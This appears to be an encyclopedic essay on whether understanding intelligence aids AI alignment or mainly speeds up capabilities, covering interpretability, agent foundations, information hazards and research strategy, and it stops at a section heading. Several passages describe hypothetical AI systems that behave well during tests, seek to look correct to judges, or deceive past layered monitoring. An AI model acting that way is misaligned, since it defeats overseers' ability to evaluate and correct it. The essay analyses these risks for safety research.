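# Does understanding how intelligence works help AI alignment, or mainly speed up AI capabilities?

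## The question and the kinds of understanding it concerns

Engineers produce today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems through training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers inside a system until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Engineers know a good deal about how to run this process but much less about why the finished systems can do what they do. Research on how intelligence works, in machines and elsewhere, tries to explain this. An explanation could help people build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. It could also help people build more powerful systems sooner, including people who take little care over what those systems will do. Researchers concerned with AI safety disagree about which effect is larger, and so about which work deserves support and how openly to report it.

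Research from 2022 provides an example of both effects. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model will tend to continue with "sat on the mat". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how a network does this using two components in different layers. The first attaches to each token a trace of the token before it. The second, which the researchers call an induction head, uses those traces to find where "cat" appeared earlier and makes the token that followed it there a likelier output. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, gave safety as their motive, on the grounds that people who understand the structures behind a model's outputs may be able to address present safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of stronger models.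 An auditor who knows the mechanism can look for it in a network, switch it off and see what changes.

Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the same finding to improve a rival to the transformer, the standard design for language models. They tested existing versions of the rival on this kind of retrieval, found that these failed, and designed a new component that could do it.

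### Basic terms

*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, whatever goal it serves. *Alignment* means that an AI system tries to do what its makers or users intend, and the word also covers the work of getting it to do so. A system may be highly capable but pursue something nobody wanted, or it may try to help but do it badly. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Much of the worry about alignment concerns AGI, because mistakes in the aims of such a capable system would be hard to contain.

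In this debate, understanding intelligence means knowing why a mind or model can do what it does, well enough to predict its behaviour in new conditions. Researchers' understanding of the retrieval mechanism meets that standard on a small scale. The mechanism works with any tokens, so a researcher can predict that a network containing it will continue a repeated string of random tokens that never appeared in its training. Olsson and colleagues use such strings to decide which components count as induction heads.

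A *recipe*, by contrast, is a set of instructions complete enough that a competent team with the necessary computing power could build the system from them. An account of how one part of a language model copies text is not enough to build a good model. A team can also follow a recipe to the end with little idea why the result works.

A *capability spillover* is a gain in capabilities that results from research done for the sake of alignment. The literature often calls this a "capabilities externality", a term from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Researchers can raise a model's score on a safety test by improving safety alone or by making the model better at everything, and the score does not distinguish the two. In an example from the same paper, work on truthfulness, which some people treat as a safety goal, can predictably make models more capable too, presumably because a model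 has to know more in order to say more that is true. The paper recommends improving the balance between safety and general capabilities and, for the more cautious, avoiding spillover altogether, because safety research ought to improve safety by more than would have happened anyway.

### Mathematical theories, trained networks and brains

There are at least three kinds of research on intelligence, and a claim about the effects of "understanding" may be true of one kind but not another.

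Mathematical theories of reasoning and agency describe how an ideal reasoner would behave, whatever it is made of. Much of this work belongs to *agent foundations*, the study of what reasoning, goals and agency are for any possible agent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses a gap in probability theory, which handles uncertainty about the world, such as whether a coin landed heads, but not uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. For example, someone may not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, even though she could work it out by arithmetic. If the digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require at least as much confidence in a consequence as in its premise, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

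Their solution treats degrees of belief as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a belief of 50% means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 50 cents. Very roughly, the reasoner is good if no trader with limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits against these prices with a strategy computable in polynomial time (that is, without the running time exploding as the problem grows). Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold every such share would keep gaining an average of 40 cents a share. To prevent this, the reasoner has to lower the price towards 10 cents without computing the digits.

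Garrabrant and colleagues prove a long list of properties from this one condition. For instance, the reasoner comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. They also construct an algorithm that satisfies the condition, and they describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to come true. The work therefore provides a fairly deep kind of understanding without a usable method.

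*Mechanistic interpretability* starts instead with a system that already works. Researchers study the internal computations of trained neural networks to explain how they produce behaviour, and the retrieval mechanism is one of their results. The Anthropic group could give a nearly complete account of networks that had only one or two layers and lacked some standard parts. Frontier models often have hundreds of layers and billions of parameters, and for large models Olsson and colleagues had to argue indirectly. They compare their method to the way neuroscientists study part of a brain by watching it develop, examining patients with damage to it, or disturbing it in animals.

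The last kind of understanding is neuroscience itself. According to one well-known account of how brains learn, certain dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and the brain uses this difference to correct its expectations. Computer scientists had already worked out a learning rule of the same form for machines, so here the idea moved from computing to biology. People who fear faster capabilities worry about ideas moving from neuroscience to AI. There is less evidence for that in this debate than there is about trained networks, and most of the argument since has concerned the mathematical theories and the networks.

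All of this differs from knowing that a method works. A *scaling law* is a curve that researchers fit to measurements showing that a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Developers can use the curve to estimate how much a larger model will improve, and can decide to spend a great deal of money on that basis. But researchers can fit the curve without knowing why it has that shape, and it is a poor guide to what the larger model will be able to do. Olsson and colleagues note that particular abilities, such as adding numbers of several digits, sometimes appear abruptly as models train or grow. Developers can therefore raise capabilities for years by relying on regularities that nobody has explained. This suggests that capabilities do not depend much on understanding, but it leaves open how much faster they would rise if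 developers had it.

### Why the order of discoveries matters

The idea of making the order of discoveries a matter of policy goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. He starts from the premise that people probably cannot prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. Some people will evade a ban, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of the others. For molecular nanotechnology, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers could acquire offensive ones. For biology, he recommended work on vaccines,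 drugs and sensors ahead of anything that helps to make weapons. *Differential development* is the same policy applied to knowledge, speeding the protective kind relative to the dangerous kind.

In such cases, the order in which advances arrive matters more than the total amount of progress, because a society cannot learn from a catastrophe that ends it. *Existential Risks* lists the futility of trial and error among the features that set these dangers apart. An alignment method that arrives a year after an uncontrollable AGI may save nobody, whereas a vaccine that arrives a year after an ordinary epidemic still saves people in the next one.

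*Slack* is the time between when people understand alignment well enough and when AGI arrives, and it is negative if AGI comes first. If a finding brings the alignment date forward by *a* years and the AGI date forward by *c* years, slack changes by *a* − *c* years. Suppose that alignment research is on course to succeed in 20 years and that AGI is 15 years away. Slack is then minus five years.

| Effect of the finding | Alignment understood in | AGI arrives in | Slack |
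|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 20 years | 15 years | −5 |
| Speeds both by 4 years | 16 years | 11 years | −5 |
| Speeds alignment by 4 years, AGI by 1 | 16 years | 14 years | −2 |
| Speeds alignment by 1 year, AGI by 4 | 19 years | 11 years | −8 |

A finding that speeds up both alignment and capabilities by four years may be excellent science, but it doesn't change the danger. The arithmetic here is easy because the numbers are invented. Researchers can measure a gain on a safety test, but no one knows how to convert ten points on such a test into years of *a*, or a better network component into years of *c*.

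When Bostrom applied the principle in 2002, he counted superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, among the technologies worth having early, though the principle has also been used to argue for slowing AI. He thought that the dangers of superintelligence would have to be faced at some point anyway, and that it could help with other dangers, for example by shortening the time between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the arrival of defences against them. The principle therefore can't be applied until someone has specified which technology protects against which.

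Bostrom's later paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It separates *data hazards*, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from *idea hazards*, where a general idea creates a risk without any detailed specification. This is close to the distinction between a recipe and an insight. The lack of a recipe does not make an idea safe, because the bare idea of using fission for a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. Drawing attention to information that is already known can also increase the danger, which Bostrom calls an *attention hazard*.

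Research on intelligence best fits his category of *development hazard*, in which progress in a field of knowledge increases technological capabilities generally and leads to harm that doesn't depend on any particular enemy. His main example is physics before the Second World War, when basic work on quantum and particle physics laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. He mentions in passing that AI pioneers may benefit from fields including neuroscience, cognitive science and the foundations of probability theory, but he does not estimate how much any of them would contribute.

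Nielsen (2025), writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *ASI existential risk*, draws a stronger conclusion from the physicist's example. Quantum mechanics made semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology possible, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen holds that nobody could have had the benefits without the rest, and that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". His claim is about truths that superhuman AI systems would uncover about the physical world, so it applies to research on intelligence only by analogy. The analogy could fail, because knowing how a mind comes to have its aims might help a builder control the mind much more than it helps anyone make it more capable.

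### Doing, publishing and sharing

People in this debate often ask whether a line of research is "net-positive", meaning that its benefits for alignment outweigh the harm from faster capabilities. They may be deciding whether anyone should do the research, whether those who do it should publish, or who should receive the results. The forum post *Anti-Slop Interventions?* moves from one of these decisions to another in a typical way. It states that most research has implications for both capabilities and safety, and "therefore should be kept secret or disclosed carefully". To get from what the research can do to who should hear of it, the argument needs further premises about the likely readers, what they would do with the results, and how soon they would have found them on their own.

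One person could think that alignment researchers needed to find the retrieval mechanism, but should have passed it to other safety groups instead of putting it on the open web. Another could agree about the risk but favour publication because outside scientists would correct and extend the work. A third might conclude that a finding too risky to publish was a poor choice of project. Bostrom's account allows for all three views. He treats investing less in discovering certain kinds of information as a separate response from secrecy or censorship, and he thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the information's benefits far outweigh its risks. *Closed sharing* is an option between full publication and silence, in which researchers pass results only to a chosen group that has agreed not to use them to advance capabilities.

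Keeping the research private does not remove the risk either. Results leak, researchers change employers, and a lab that studies its own models for safety can use what it learns to make them more capable. Privacy also hinders alignment, because an alignment method protects people only if those who build AGI know about it and use it.

Writers have given four broad answers to whether understanding intelligence helps alignment or mainly speeds up capabilities. Some argue that it favours alignment, because people cannot reliably direct a system they do not understand. Others argue that it mainly speeds up capabilities, because far more people and money are devoted to making AI systems stronger, and the same findings are open to them. A third group thinks the balance depends on how close the knowledge is to instructions for building AI systems, or on which part of intelligence it explains. A fourth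 doubts that anyone can estimate the balance reliably, because the effects of a discovery depend on too many later decisions by other people.

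## The case that understanding favours alignment

Developers have made AI systems far more capable without knowing why their methods work. People who think that understanding favours alignment doubt that alignment can advance in the same way. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers can raise capabilities by trial and error. They change something, train a system, and keep the change if the system does better.
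2. This works because they can see the failures and afford more of them. A model that can't do arithmetic gets its sums wrong, and its makers try again.
3. With a sufficiently capable system, a failure of alignment might leave nobody able to try again. The system might also behave well until it was in a position to do serious harm.
4. Developers therefore have to predict how such a system will behave before they put it in that position.
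5. To predict its behaviour in conditions they have never tested, they need to know why it behaves as it does.

If this is right, further understanding should be worth more to alignment than to capabilities, because capabilities can advance without it and alignment eventually can't.

### What trial and error leaves open

Evolution, the usual example of how far trial and error can go, produced human intelligence without any understanding of how intelligence works. Nate Soares (2018) makes this point in an account of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. Similarly, gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce its error, and nobody has to know what those numbers come to represent.

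Evolution selected genes for leaving descendants, but the brains those genes built pursued things that only tended to go with having descendants, such as sweet food and sex. As a result, people now eat ice cream and use birth control. Soares fears that AI developers will likewise select systems for success at one target and get systems that pursue another.

Good results in training may not show what a system is trying to do. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Suppose developers reward a system for answers that look right to human judges. A system that tries to be correct and one that tries to look correct will give much the same answers wherever the judges know the subject. On questions the judges get wrong, the one that tries to look correct earns more reward. A commenter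 objected that people reward each other for seeming friendly, yet many people really are friendly. That is a good objection to the claim that such training must produce a deceiver, but developers still can't tell from the reward which kind of system they have.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares training a model to growing a plant. Developers choose the conditions, such as the network's basic design and its data, but they don't design the mechanisms that emerge, so they can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. They can question the model to look for deceit, but Amodei compares this to asking someone if they are a terrorist. Developers also have to search by trial and error for "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into revealing what its makers wanted it to withhold,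 and there are a huge number of possible prompts to try.

Amodei hopes that interpretability will provide something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high probability of finding a tendency to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" on this within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If such systems count as AGI and the scan counts as understanding alignment well enough, that understanding would arrive three to nine years after AGI. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, which would nearly close the gap. Amodei also wanted limits on chip exports to China, so that democratic countries could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability. He adds that partial progress is useful because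 every advance helps developers diagnose some problems.

Soares gives a different reason for distrusting tests in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He imagines a country that wants to know whether Bob would abuse power as its dictator. The citizens first make Bob the mock dictator of a town, where he behaves well. But this only shows how he behaves when he has no army and the townspeople are watching him and can remove him. With a good theory of Bob's mind, the citizens could work out what he would do with an army, or stage a rehearsal that he would experience as real.

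### Deconfusion and the rocket

MIRI's researchers think people lack both a theory of how AI systems work and concepts clear enough to state the problem. Soares calls the remedy *deconfusion*, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He uses infinity as an example. When he was ten, he couldn't see how 8 plus infinity could equal infinity, or what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was still a worse mathematician than they were, but he could think about infinity coherently because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had developed since.

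Soares gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go extremely well. Nobody needs to worry that it will take over the world, partly because it reasons about a Go board and not about the world. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system reasons about the world, so it would help to know exactly what that means. It can't require an accurate picture of reality, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about a forest they believed was full of spirits. Soares can't say why their muddled picture counts as a small model of reality while a chessboard doesn't. Developers who can't explain this either will have trouble testing whether a system has begun to reason about the world.

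This explains why MIRI valued its work on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of mathematical uncertainty, even though the theory was impractical. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. Soares cared less about the algorithm than about someone now being able to write down such a theory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defends this kind of work in MIRI's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso thinks getting to the Moon is a job for engineers, who should point a spaceplane at it and steer as they go. Beth, a mathematician, replies that nobody can describe a path that would get there, even for a simplified rocket. Her institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball from an ideal cannon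 so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that no one can solve it.

Alfonso's proposal to steer is the dialogue's version of trial and error. Beth answers that the steering fins may stop working high up, so a pilot could adjust a good course but couldn't turn round after a bad one. She doesn't expect mathematics to make a landing certain. The aim is to raise the chance of success, which is now close to zero. Another MIRI essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, uses the same comparison to distinguish alignment from two other jobs, launching a rocket safely and choosing where on the Moon to land. Someone could do both well and still not know how to reach the chosen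 site.

The dialogue explains what MIRI believes but gives little reason to believe it. Someone who thinks today's methods mostly work will not accept that AI researchers are missing anything as basic as calculus. Even if they are, finding the missing idea might not be enough. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that a Moon mission needed Newtonian mechanics but also solutions to many other problems, many at least as hard.

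Yudkowsky makes the claim about missing knowledge more directly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work robustly. This suggests that alignment lacks knowledge more than anything else. But readers of that textbook would presumably also learn how to build a superintelligence, and some of them might build one without learning how to align it.

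Soares had already considered in 2018 whether such knowledge comes in separable parts. One of his examples is interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single approximate value. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, the computer reports that its square root lies between 2 and 3. Inventing this method took careful thought about rounding errors, and it doesn't make computers faster. It only guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed. If deconfusion leads to results of this kind, it will help alignment without advancing capabilities. He contrasts this with probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought that either outcome was plausible and that it was very hard to tell in advance which one a given insight would produce.

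### Understanding as ordinary engineering

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that alignment is a special case. In most of science and engineering, he says, people build useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. Parts thrown together at random either fail or have unintended side effects. He concludes that people should understand AI techniques better, even if this brings AGI closer.

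Shah's view conflicts with the first step of the asymmetry argument. He denies that random tinkering works surprisingly well in AI, and says it only seems to because outsiders never see the failed attempts. If he is right, capabilities need understanding too. He also finds the division between capabilities and alignment less useful than most people in this debate do.

One worry is that a little understanding could be worse than none, if it is enough to make systems powerful but not safe. Shah distrusts this argument because it depends on a more complicated picture of the world, including a guess about how close developers are to the dangerous middle stage. He also notes that if people must pass through that stage, the best plan may be to race through it or to work in secret until they know how to build something both capable and safe. These recommendations are odd, but that doesn't show that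 there is no such stage. Shah expects his view to be less accurate if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

### Serial and parallel research

In 2022 Soares added an argument about time. He distinguished *parallel* research, which more people can finish sooner, from *serial* research, in which each step depends on ideas from the step before, so extra people don't help much. Soares thinks the theoretical part of alignment is largely serial. The history of electromagnetism, which he had discussed in 2018, illustrates this kind of research. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with experiments and diagrams, guided by an intuition he couldn't express formally. James Clerk Maxwell later turned that intuition into a few equations, but he needed to read Faraday's work first, so they couldn't have done the two steps in parallel.

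As an illustration, he supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each, however many people join in. Different people can work on the four problems at the same time, so alignment takes 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, slack is one year. The table shows how some changes would affect the slack; the last row is an addition to his example.

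| Change | Alignment understood in | AGI arrives in | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 26 years | +1 |
| Ten times as many researchers | 25 years | 26 years | +1 |
| All 900 parallel person-years done, AGI 2 years sooner | 25 years | 24 years | −1 |
| All four long problems shortened by 3 years, AGI 2 years sooner | 22 years | 24 years | +2 |

In this model, a project that completed the parallel work would turn success into failure. It could claim to have done nine-tenths of alignment research while losing only two years out of 26, but the alignment date depends on the slowest part of the research. Even shortening three of the four long problems would leave that date unchanged.

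Soares uses this against people who justify capabilities work by saying that it helps alignment more. They may say that many of the best minds will turn to alignment once AGI is close, giving the field more researcher-years than it lost. Soares replies that these researchers would add parallel labour, when what the field lacked was time for serial work. He feels much better about theoretical work in agent foundations, even where it might raise capabilities, because its contribution is mostly serial. He expects that many researchers could study an existing AI system in parallel, so his argument supports interpretability less than it supports theory.

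Soares invented the numbers, and history supports them only loosely. He says physicists and mathematicians have often built a whole field around slightly wrong concepts that a new generation later replaced, and he doubts that a field could go through three such rounds in five years. But few of those fields had thousands of well-funded people trying to speed them up. The model also leaves out the structure of capabilities research. Much of that research is parallel, since developers can run many experiments at once and buy more computers, but they also learn from one generation of models before they design the next. If capabilities research also has long serial chains, understanding could shorten those too.

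Some of the serial work may also have to wait until there is a suitable system to study. The LessWrong post that gave the example of the judges argues that people can't learn to align AGI until they know how it works, and that slower, earlier capabilities research would give them longer to find out. One reply to the post compares ten years of research in which only the last two reveal the kind of system that will become AGI with six years in which researchers can study that kind of system throughout. If a year of work before the system appears is worth a fraction *f* of a year spent studying it, the longer period is worth 8*f* + 2 years and the shorter one is worth 6, so the longer period is better only if *f* is more than one half. MIRI's theorists presumably think it is, since they expect their concepts to apply to any agent. Researchers who learn mainly by examining networks have more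 reason to prefer the six years.

Other replies to the post dispute that people learn how systems work by building them. One critic compares a typical AI experiment to trying a new engine and finding that it runs better or worse than expected. The critic argues that this provides very little information, and that engineers learn more by putting thermometers and pressure sensors inside the engine. The post's defenders reasonably answer that someone has to build the engine first.

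### Whether alignment needs new ideas about intelligence

The best-known alternative to MIRI's approach comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked with MIRI's ideas and later worked at OpenAI. He argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that reveals no fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. He said researchers should work out how to align such a system, and that they could start at once with existing methods.

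This contains a forecast about how AGI will arrive and a proposal for aligning it. The forecast is consistent with the asymmetry argument, since on both accounts capabilities can rise without understanding. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo thinks events have borne out the forecast, because AGI is now much closer and researchers have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. The disagreement is over whether alignment can also be achieved without new ideas.

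According to *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, Christiano believes that researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within about ten years or prove it impossible. On this view, the lack of a solution so far is little evidence of how hard alignment is. If the clean versions are impossible, the remaining problem is messier and takes more concerted effort, but tends to consist of a long list of fairly easy tasks that many people can share. That is close to the opposite of Soares's picture. The same issue reports that MIRI thinks aligning prosaic AGI is probably impossible.

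Ngo argues that people could use an understanding of intelligence to align a neural network that someone else had built without it. He is optimistic about agent foundations for this reason, though his essay mostly criticises the alignment field. He says that MIRI and Christiano, on opposite sides of the debate, both wrongly treated such an understanding as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. On that view, it would arrive too late or go unused if companies built AGI from neural networks anyway. Ngo thinks Christiano missed the other use because he treated building AGI and aligning it as separate steps, when developers will apply alignment techniques throughout training.

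A theory of what goals are could, for instance, help interpretability researchers work out what to look for inside a network. This would make the asymmetry argument much more practical, since the theorists would no longer have to compete with the companies to build AGI. So far, Ngo has only described this use, and no one has shown that concepts developed for ideal reasoners correspond to anything in a real network.

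Christiano is also less opposed to understanding than the word "prosaic" suggests. By the time of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he was working on a new kind of proof system that might help solve alignment by explaining a model's behaviour. Explaining why one network behaves as it does would meet the asymmetry argument's requirement for prediction, even if it didn't explain anything about minds in general. So prosaic alignment is mainly an objection to MIRI's version of the argument, in which the missing knowledge is about intelligence itself.

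### Whether testing could be enough

A more serious challenge comes from people who expect to rely mainly on testing and monitoring. People have shaped minds before without understanding them. Christiano answers the comparison with evolution by pointing to selective breeding. Unlike evolution, breeders set out to make animals gentle, and they succeeded long before anyone knew about genes. Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that bringing up children is an important analogue of training AI systems. Parents don't treat a child as an adversary whose every weakness they must foresee, and most of them have no theory of how a child's brain works.

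Aviation is another example, and it counts against the idea that control has to come first. A commenter on Soares's 2023 essay recalls that the Wright brothers followed the published theory of flight, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own measurements. They solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. In deep learning, too, developers can usually try a method on small models and see whether it still works as the models grow, and monitoring gives them more chances to notice a mistake. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano told AI Impacts that he was relatively optimistic partly because there are several "saving throws", further ways for things to turn out well after something has gone wrong.

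Defenders of the asymmetry argument can reply that a dog doesn't know what the breeder is selecting for, and that a glider doesn't fly differently when nobody is watching. A child might know what its parents want and behave differently when they aren't watching, but children inherit a human brain and are weaker than their parents for many years. An AI system that recognised tests could behave well in order to pass them, and even many passed tests would then be evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Several layers of monitoring don't help much if the same deception gets past all of them.

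Understanding doesn't completely solve this problem either. Soares points out that Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions but would fail anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A theory of how AI systems think might likewise fit every laboratory result and fail on the first system with a real opportunity to take control. It would still be better than a list of passed tests, because it gives reasons to expect the new case to resemble the old ones, which other people can check.

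The asymmetry argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that developers can't learn what they need from failures they survive. If capabilities rise gradually and weaker systems go wrong in the same ways as stronger ones, developers can find many alignment problems by trial and error, and understanding is useful but not especially scarce. If the dangerous failures appear only when a system can hide them or act on them, practice on weaker systems won't reliably reveal them. Which case holds depends on how closely the systems that developers can safely test resemble the ones they can't, and comparisons with evolution, rockets or dogs can't settle that.

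Even if alignment needs understanding more than capabilities do, capabilities may gain more from it. Suppose that AGI is 20 years away, that alignment requires ten insights, and that researchers find and publish one every 18 months. They will have all ten in 15 years, five years before AGI. Now suppose that each insight also brings AGI a year closer, though capabilities don't need any of them. AGI then arrives after 12 years, when researchers have only eight of the ten. By 2023 Soares had come to expect something like this, and guessed that a science of AI would produce big gains in capabilities before big gains in alignment.

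## The case that understanding mainly speeds capabilities

People who expect understanding to help capabilities more than alignment have four main reasons. Capabilities researchers are better placed to use whatever anyone learns. Tools good enough to help alignment would also help capabilities. Developers may use each gain in understanding to build systems that nobody understands. Developers also want the ability to steer AI systems, and can sell it. Each reason has its own premises, so a good objection to one may not apply to the others. Much of this debate took place in 2023 and concerned mechanistic interpretability.

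### Who acts on an insight

People can usually improve a machine more easily if they know how it works. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways this could happen with neural networks. Researchers might try to make a network easier to interpret and also make it more capable, though Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this. A finding might give someone else an idea for a better network, as the work on induction heads did for Fu and colleagues. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development. A team that wants a model to learn some concept trains it, tests it, and guesses what went wrong. The team would need fewer attempts if a tool showed whether the network had learned the concept.

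Understanding how intelligence works favours capabilities only if capabilities researchers are the ones who use it. Hobbhahn and Chan think they mostly would be, since most people in machine learning want to improve capabilities or have careers that reward it. A finding presented at a large conference will therefore reach mostly these people, although alignment researchers may read it more carefully.

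Hobbhahn and Chan also expect a few findings to account for most of the good and most of the harm. One candidate is a full explanation of *superposition*, the way a network seems to store more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. This could make language models much easier to understand, but it might also show how to build them with a tenth of the computing power. Publishing five minor results without harm is therefore weak evidence about the effects of publishing a major one.

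One commenter on their post drew the opposite conclusion from the imbalance in numbers, arguing that publishing helps interpretability much more in relative terms because far fewer people work on it than on capabilities. Suppose a result makes all 100 interpretability researchers 10% more productive, and does the same for 10 out of 10,000 capabilities researchers. It speeds up interpretability by 10% and capabilities by only 0.01%. The argument is fair for tools that help only the researchers who use them, but less convincing for ideas, because one capabilities researcher can turn a finding into a better network that everyone else then copies.

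The commenters also disagreed about how often that would happen. Some thought it unlikely, since improving networks is hard and many people already try to do it directly. Others pointed to nuclear physics, as Bostrom had. Two of them discussed a bet on whether good engineers would put anything by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, among the ten best things to read to become better at machine-learning engineering. The sceptic offered even odds that they wouldn't, but the other wanted two to one because the list was so short.

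Stephen Casper, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan included in their post, pointed out that many methods for making a network more interpretable make it worse at its task, such as forcing it to keep its concepts separate or to send information through a narrow bottleneck. There are exceptions, but in most existing examples the more interpretable model is less capable. This answers the worry that making a network more interpretable will also make it more capable. It doesn't rule out the other two routes, because researchers can use what they learn from a less capable network to improve a normal one. Companies that compete on performance will also be slow to adopt methods that reduce it, which limits what those methods can do for alignment.

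### Why a harmless record may not be reassuring

Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two papers in which research on how particular networks work had led to gains in capabilities. They didn't find this very reassuring, because they thought a tool that was better for alignment would probably also help capabilities more, since both benefits come from the insight it provides. On this view, interpretability may have done little harm only because it was too weak to have much effect of any kind.

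Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor to the post, proposed a standard for how much understanding alignment requires. He thought researchers would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, in the programming language C and without any automatic training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Nobody was close to this. His argument continues as follows:

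1. Researchers found present network designs mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork".
2. There is little sign that such designs come close to the best that existing computers and data allow.
3. People who understood a language model well enough to write one would probably see how to do much better.
4. The understanding that alignment needs therefore carries a high risk of massive gains in capabilities.

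A hand-written GPT-2 would not be an advance, since it would only match an old model. The gain would have to come from seeing what the trained network does badly or wastefully. That is plausible if the network clumsily carries out a fairly small number of general procedures. But its ability might consist largely of a vast number of small facts about words and the world, and a full account of them could be extremely long and suggest few improvements. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports that Olah thought a faithful translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a computer operating system.

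A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post defended a similar view using AlphaGo as an example. If a tool let people understand the program well enough to rewrite its method in C and throw the network away, the commenter would expect large gains in capabilities. The commenter considered tools that can't do anything remotely like this safe, but not much help to alignment either. The commenter also drew the same lesson from quantum mechanics as Nielsen did. Some insights may help alignment or capabilities a bit more, but people would often find out which only years after publication.

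Even if both benefits grow together, capabilities don't necessarily gain more. Suppose that *u* units of understanding bring alignment forward by *pu* years and AGI forward by *qu* years. Slack then changes by (*p* − *q*)*u* years, so more understanding helps if *p* is larger and does harm if *q* is larger. We can't tell which is larger from proportionality alone, or from a record in which *u* has stayed close to zero. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar condition for computing power, another shared input. In its model of competing developers, the effect of cheaper computing on safety depends on whether safety or performance increases faster with computing power.

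Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, accepts that the two benefits are fairly closely correlated. He still thinks that successful interpretability would be far better on balance than most capabilities work, and that getting good at it is probably crucial to alignment. He therefore believes that *p* is larger than *q*. But a project could be better than most capabilities work and still reduce slack. More usefully, Nanda suggests identifying and avoiding lines of research that help capabilities much more than alignment. He considers superposition well worth studying despite the possible spillover.

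### Which gains come first

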